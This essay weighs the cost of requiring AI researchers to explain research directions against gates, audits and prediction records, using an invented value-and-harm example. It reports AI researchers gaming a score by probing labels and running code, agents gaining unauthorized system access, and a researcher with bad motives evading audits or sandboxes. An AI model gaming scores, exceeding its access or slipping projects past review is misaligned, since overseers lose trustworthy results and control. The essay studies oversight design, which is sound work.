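These experiments mostly test whether giving reasons improves the choice. Institutions also want reasons for other purposes, and some of the same evidence supports those purposes.

When people give reasons, others can check them. Experts in the seed-grant experiment were harsher on proposals in their own area, probably because they found real problems, and they seemed better at telling the best proposals apart. Having to answer to someone can also improve people's own judgment. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments where accountability made people's probability estimates better calibrated, so that things they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

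Justification also lets people work together. Li describes peer review as turning thousands of separate submissions into a public research agenda. A panel can notice that six applicants want to do nearly the same study, which none of the six could know. In the forecasting tournament, people held accountable only for accuracy were less effective at sharing what they knew. If an AI researcher can't say why it likes project D, other researchers can't apply the idea elsewhere or tell it that they tried something similar last year.

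Taxpayers who fund research also have a fair claim to know what they are paying for, but a written rationale isn't the only way to satisfy them. In a second paper from 2011, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss agencies that get the blame for every missed threat and every false alarm. They propose measures of accuracy transparent enough to convince opposing political camps that nobody has slanted the estimates. An AI researcher could build a similar public record of its accuracy, but only after finishing many projects. Until then, its overseers could judge it only by its reasons.

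### Which of this holds for an AI researcher?

Many problems with human grant applications come from applicants' need to protect their careers. Chang and colleagues note that conforming to standard practice is prudent, because a person whose project fails can still claim to have done everything right. Nintil adds that scientists design projects around what they expect funders to accept, so some of the harm from requiring justification is that certain projects are never proposed. An AI researcher has no job to lose, but training it on reviewers' verdicts would give it the same incentive to conform, and it might have picked up some caution from reading human proposals. Funders can't remove applicants' career concerns, but developers can choose not to train on the verdicts.

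In another respect, the gate would restrict an AI researcher more than a human one. Nintil points out that scientists often propose work they have already partly done and spend some of the money on other things. This gives human researchers some room to try ideas they can't justify. In the mini-paper system, the code has to match the written plan, so an AI researcher couldn't quietly run a pilot of project D on the money for project A.

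People and models both seem to have limited insight into their own reasons. Models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer, much as the students probably didn't know why they liked a jam. But overseers can keep the demand for reasons from damaging an AI researcher's choice. They can record its pick before it knows that anyone will ask for reasons, then ask, though the explanation will then have played no part in the choice. They can also measure the damage by running the same choice a hundred times with the requirement and a hundred times without, and counting how often D wins. Wilson and Schooler had to compare different groups of students, because a student who has already chosen a jam can't repeat that first choice.

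Grant reviewers are the applicants' peers, with similar training and often similar projects. Humans reviewing an AI researcher's proposals would be more distant. In the seed-grant experiment, more distant reviewers gave higher scores and probably noticed fewer problems. The same effect here would make the gate easier to pass and less useful. But all of those reviewers were medical researchers at one university, so the pattern may not extend to a proposer that judges research very differently. The penalty for novelty, if it is real, should apply more directly to an AI researcher's proposals, because it comes from reviewers extending what they know to ideas it doesn't fit, whoever wrote the proposal. Boudreau and colleagues argue that adding more reviewers wouldn't remove it. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the AI researcher might be more open to D, but it would share the researcher's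 blind spots.

The advantage of judging people on results may be the finding that applies least well to AI researchers. Forecasters in the tournament couldn't make North Korea test a missile, so they could only improve their scores by forecasting better. An AI researcher chooses its own project and often how to measure success, so it could also improve its score by choosing a measure that is easy to inflate. Results also came in every week or two in the tournament, while the effect of training order in project D might take months to appear.

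## When is requiring an explanation worth its price?

An approval gate for research directions is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the lost research and the reviewers' time. Nobody has measured these for AI researchers, but an invented example gives a rough idea of how much harm a gate would have to prevent. The answer depends largely on how often the gate rejects the very best ideas and whether overseers can check the results afterwards.

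### Paying per token and paying per project

Keeping reasoning readable adds a small, continuing overhead. A developer who runs a smaller model for longer uses more compute on every answer, and one who passes over a more efficient design gets less out of every token. An AI researcher explains a direction only once, however long the project runs. If a project uses 50 million tokens, a 10% monitorability tax comes to 5 million tokens, while a two-page rationale takes perhaps 1,500.

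Having people review a rationale costs much more than having the AI write it. Chen and colleagues put the inference for one AI researcher at roughly $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. If two people each spend six minutes on a proposal, about the pace of the reviewers in *TASTE*, the review costs $30, as much as 7.5 hours of the AI researcher's inference. That is a trivial expense for a months-long study like project D. But the mini-paper system made 1,601 attempts, each with about half an hour of training, and reviewing them all this way would have taken 320 hours of reviewer time and cost about $48,000. Requiring review therefore makes more sense for a few large commitments than for many small ones.

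The token tax causes a small, fairly predictable loss in everything the model does, which a developer can estimate from computing bills and test scores. A gate usually does little harm, because most of the ideas it rejects wouldn't have worked, but occasionally it rejects one worth more than all the others combined.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI researcher proposes 100 directions. Ninety are worth 0, nine are worth 1 each and one is worth 50, for a total of 59. These numbers are made up, but research results tend to be lopsided. In the NIH data, the mean number of citations per grant was two and a half times the median.

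The gate passes 80% of ordinary directions, regardless of quality. If it also passes the best one 80% of the time, the expected value falls from 59 to 0.8 × 59 = 47.2. If the best idea looks strange to reviewers and they pass it only 40% of the time, the expected value is 0.8 × 9 + 0.4 × 50 = 27.2. The loss is 11.8 in the first case and 31.8 in the second, although the gate rejects about 20 projects in both.

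This assumes that the developer has enough computing time for all 100 directions, so nothing replaces a rejected project. It also assumes that the projects' values can be added together, that reviewing uses no resources, and that writing a rationale neither improves an idea nor changes which ideas the AI researcher proposes. The assumption about computing time matters most. A developer who had computing time for only 80 projects, and would otherwise have picked them at random, would get 47.2 with or without the first gate. An AI researcher with good taste would pick better than random, so gating it would still lose some value.

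Let H be the expected harm from running all 100 directions, in the same units, and f the share of that harm the gate prevents. Harm includes people relying on a flawed safety result, or an agent breaking into someone else's systems. The gate breaks even when f × H equals the value it loses. If it prevents half the harm, the first gate breaks even when H is 23.6 and the second when H is 63.6.

The second figure is more than 59, the value of all the research, so the developer shouldn't run the program without a gate. Even with the gate, the directions that passed would yield 27.2 and do 31.8 of expected harm, so it would be better to cancel the whole program.

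More generally, let V be the total value and L the value lost to the gate. Using the gate beats running everything if fH > L, and it beats running nothing if V − L > (1 − f)H. Both conditions can hold for some H only if f > L/V, so the gate must block a larger share of the harm than of the value. The first gate must therefore block more than 20% of the harm, and the second more than 54%. Reviewers who can't tell harmful directions from harmless ones would block about 20% of each, and their gate would not be the best option at any level of potential harm.

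### When a score can settle the matter

The best evidence against a gate comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI smarter than they are.

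The problem has a single score, the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

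Many of the successes came from directions that Wen, Qiu and colleagues had expected to fail. In one direction, which they call "alien", the AI researcher scored each training example by how well its label fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, then trained on the half that fitted best. This recovered 0.75 of the gap. If they had been approving directions in advance, they would have been most likely to block the ones they expected to fail.

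They also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the AI researchers made much less progress. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and committing to them early wasted computing time. A fixed workflow also hurt progress. Without one, the AI researchers would test a doubtful assumption using little compute before starting a full training run. These comparisons come from development runs, not full-scale experiments, but they are directly relevant to requiring researchers to present a finished argument before they try anything. Light guidance did help. The group improved faster and ended higher when each AI researcher started from a different, deliberately vague direction than when all nine chose freely and converged on a few similar ideas.

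The AI researchers could game the score, though. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, some ran the code to check whether it worked. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. None of the authors had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and concluded that people need to inspect both the results and the methods. An explanation of the overall direction probably wouldn't have revealed much, since the AI researchers could find such shortcuts while working on almost any project.

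A high score also didn't guarantee that a method would work elsewhere. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no significant improvement.

In the invented example, the value of a gate also depends on how well results are checked. Suppose the expected harm is 50 and a gate would prevent half of whatever harm remains after other checks. If tests catch 90% of the bad results before anyone relies on them, only 5 units of harm remain and the gate prevents 2.5, which doesn't justify losing even 11.8. If tests catch only 10%, 45 units remain and the gate prevents 22.5, which justifies the first gate but not the second. Tests of the final result don't prevent harm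 done during the work, such as an escape from a sandbox.

Anthropic chose its problem because it was unusually easy to score, and says most alignment problems are messier. Carlsmith calls easily scored problems "number-go-up" tasks and puts conceptual research at the other end. A gate has more harm to prevent in conceptual research, because tests catch less of it. But reviewers there have only arguments to judge by, so they probably prevent a smaller share of the harm. The case for a gate is therefore strongest between the two ends, where nobody can check the result soon but reviewers can check much of the plan. Project D is an example, with its slow results and checkable design.

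### Alternatives to a full gate

Overseers can ask for explanations without making approval depend on them. The table compares five designs using the invented example, with reviewers who would approve the best idea only 40% of the time. The values do not include harm or the resources used for review.

| Design | Expected value | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval gate | 27.2 | Stops a dangerous project before it starts | Usually blocks the best idea |
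| Explanations that people read but never reward | 59.0 | Reveals habits across many projects | Stops nothing by itself |
| Predictions fixed before each experiment | 59.0 | Builds a track record | Reveals little about motives |
| Random audits of one direction in ten | 55.8 | Finds repeated misconduct | Will probably miss a single disaster |
| Full gate, plus five places for rejected directions | 48.2 | Rescues ideas that nobody can justify | Gives bad projects a way around review |

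Reading explanations without rewarding them follows the Frontier Model Forum's norm for chains of thought, but pressure to please reviewers can still return through the training data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that the full logs of AI researchers, including their failures, would be useful for training later ones. If a developer keeps only the logs of projects that reviewers liked, the next AI researcher trained on them learns to write rationales that reviewers like, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

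"Never reward" may be too strict a rule. Anwar and colleagues tested a reward for informative reasoning, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses even from models whose reasoning hadn't already deteriorated. Until someone tests such a reward on research proposals, it is safer not to reward them.

Locking in predictions before an experiment takes little effort and doesn't block any research. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a system that studies how simulated four-legged robots learn to navigate. Each experiment has a card that pairs the AI researcher's prediction with the outcome, and the system can't alter the card to make a failed hypothesis look like a success. The system falsified one of its own hypotheses this way and found a bottleneck that the project had overlooked. However, only a separate component that stores the user's research preferences may make subjective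 judgments, so the system doesn't rely on the AI researcher's own taste.

In the mini-paper system of Chen and colleagues, the AI researcher commits to a plan but not to a forecast. Adding a forecast would take one more line. After 50 predictions at 80% confidence, overseers would expect about 40 to come true. If only 25 did, they would know not to trust the AI researcher's confidence. But forecasts would not expose an AI researcher that picked project D because the project's measure of success is easy to inflate, since it would correctly predict a high score.

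Random audits let reviewers spend an hour on one project in ten instead of six minutes on each. The auditors in the table can stop a project and are as bad at recognizing the best idea as the gate's reviewers, but they lose a tenth as much value because they see only a tenth of the directions. Suppose the AI researcher slips in 20 projects with measures that can be inflated, and an audit recognizes such a project half the time. Each project then has a 5% chance of being caught, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researcher instead slips in a single catastrophic project, the chance of catching it is 5%.

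The last design keeps the gate but lets the AI researcher run five of the directions that reviewers rejected, without having to convince anyone. Under the table's assumptions, when the gate has rejected the best direction, the AI researcher includes it among its five 70% of the time, which adds 0.6 × 0.7 × 50 = 21. Of the five designs, only this one directly uses judgment the AI researcher can't put into words, but an AI researcher with a bad motive would also use one of these runs for its project. Overseers could limit the runs to small sandboxed experiments and check the results more strictly than usual.

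These designs combine easily. For most empirical work with a decent test of success, fixed predictions and random audits seem better than a full gate. A gate makes sense for the few projects that could do serious damage while they run. Reviewers of those projects should judge how dangerous the work is, not how promising the idea is.

### Breakthroughs that nobody can explain

Some people expect that requiring explanations will hold research back. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Carter writes that some loss of legibility may be inevitable if AI systems are to make scientific breakthroughs. Top chess engines often play moves that grandmasters can't fully understand, but people trust the engines because they win. Since AlphaZero, a human partner has added nothing to an engine's play. Carter suspects that AI scientists will likewise do better without human involvement.

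Carter still thinks people need to understand discoveries. A discovery is useful only once it becomes a drug, a material or a policy, and people can't deploy a discovery they can't interpret. Carter therefore proposes a translation layer of systems built to explain AI findings to human researchers instead of making new ones. This approach requires findings to be understandable, but an AI researcher can reach a clear finding from a direction it never explained. If project D shows that reversing the order of training examples doubles a model's rate of lying, anyone can repeat the experiment without knowing why the AI researcher chose it.

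*Limits to Legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more relevant to research directions. AlphaGo could write out its search through possible moves, but not how its neural network evaluates which positions are promising. A Go master who played only the moves that are easiest to justify would play much worse. Worse, someone who invents an argument to justify a sound intuition may drop the conclusion when the argument is refuted.

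The essay recommends saying where a judgment comes from and what its track record is. An AI researcher could tell reviewers that it can't explain its preference for D, that it learned from the outcomes of 100,000 projects, and that 40 of its last 50 confident predictions came true. Reviewers can check those predictions, but they can't check two pages of elegant motivation in the same way. However, a good record on short experiments may be little evidence of how well the AI can judge a long one. *Limits to Legibility* also concedes that two experts can't settle a dispute about AI safety by playing each other, as they could in Go, and the case for trusting unexplained judgment is weakest where no such test exists.

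### Should safety research be an exception?

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a strict position in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that no advance in AI capabilities justifies making AI systems harder to scrutinize. They write after a summer in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. Their argument is about holding AI systems accountable, and applying it to research directions would extend it.

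There is a good argument for taking that step in safety research. A flawed safety study can make people confident in a dangerous model, whereas a failed attempt to improve a model's coding gets noticed because the model codes badly. If an AI researcher proposes project A, the better test for dishonest answers, overseers have reason to ask why it chose this test over another, because a test with a blind spot would be very useful to a dishonest model. In the example, H could be far larger than 59.

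But banning unexplained directions could also make AI less safe, because the direction worth 50 might be the method that would have kept the next model honest. And if the AI researcher can write a convincing rationale for anything, the ban stops very little. A better rule would let overseers run an unexplained safety project under tight containment, then have them refuse to use its result in training or safeguards until people understand why the method works. That refusal would be absolute, but it would come after the project had produced evidence to examine. The rule depends on containment, which has failed at several companies this year, so projects that involve dangerous capabilities or internet access would still need approval before they start.

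### Falling behind

A developer that accepts either tax may lose ground to competitors that don't. Suppose a gate prevents 20 units of harm but takes 11.8 units of value from the developer. The gate is worth having overall, but if half of that harm would have fallen on other people, the developer gains only 10 units, less than the 11.8 it loses, and is better off without the gate.

IAPS describes preserving readable reasoning as a coordination problem of this kind, and argues that the size of the tax determines whether voluntary agreements would be enough or governments would have to act. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the IAPS paper's co-authors, questions whether coordination is a good idea, citing a real risk that it backfires. It asks researchers to find out how much efficiency is at stake and to look for ways to reduce the loss.

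Several recent proposals would make developers report how monitorable their models are. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, chose five indicators from 21 candidates:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4
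- how the model does on a set of faithfulness tests
- what share of harmful behavior gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone

They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fully report the last indicator and partly report the other four. Differences in method make the companies hard to compare. Shared reporting could reassure each company that its competitors are bearing the tax too, but publicity doesn't always change what a company does. OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has also warned against a race into unmonitorability. It adds that under the EU's code of practice, companies file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office.

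Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would also cover internal prototypes. Companies would report, with outside verification, the longest computation a model can do without writing anything readable, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. After 25 expert interviews and a literature review, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expect the foundations of current oversight to erode unless someone intervenes. Their paper, *Loss of Oversight*, makes the broader recommendation that developers track and report these changes.

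These proposals concern models and don't cover how AI researchers choose their projects. Rationales for those choices would be hard to publish, since they reveal what a company plans to work on next. But Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose roughly how much they invest in designs that could hide reasoning, for example as a share of their research computing. A developer could similarly report what share of its AI researchers' computing time goes to directions that no person has reviewed, without revealing those directions.
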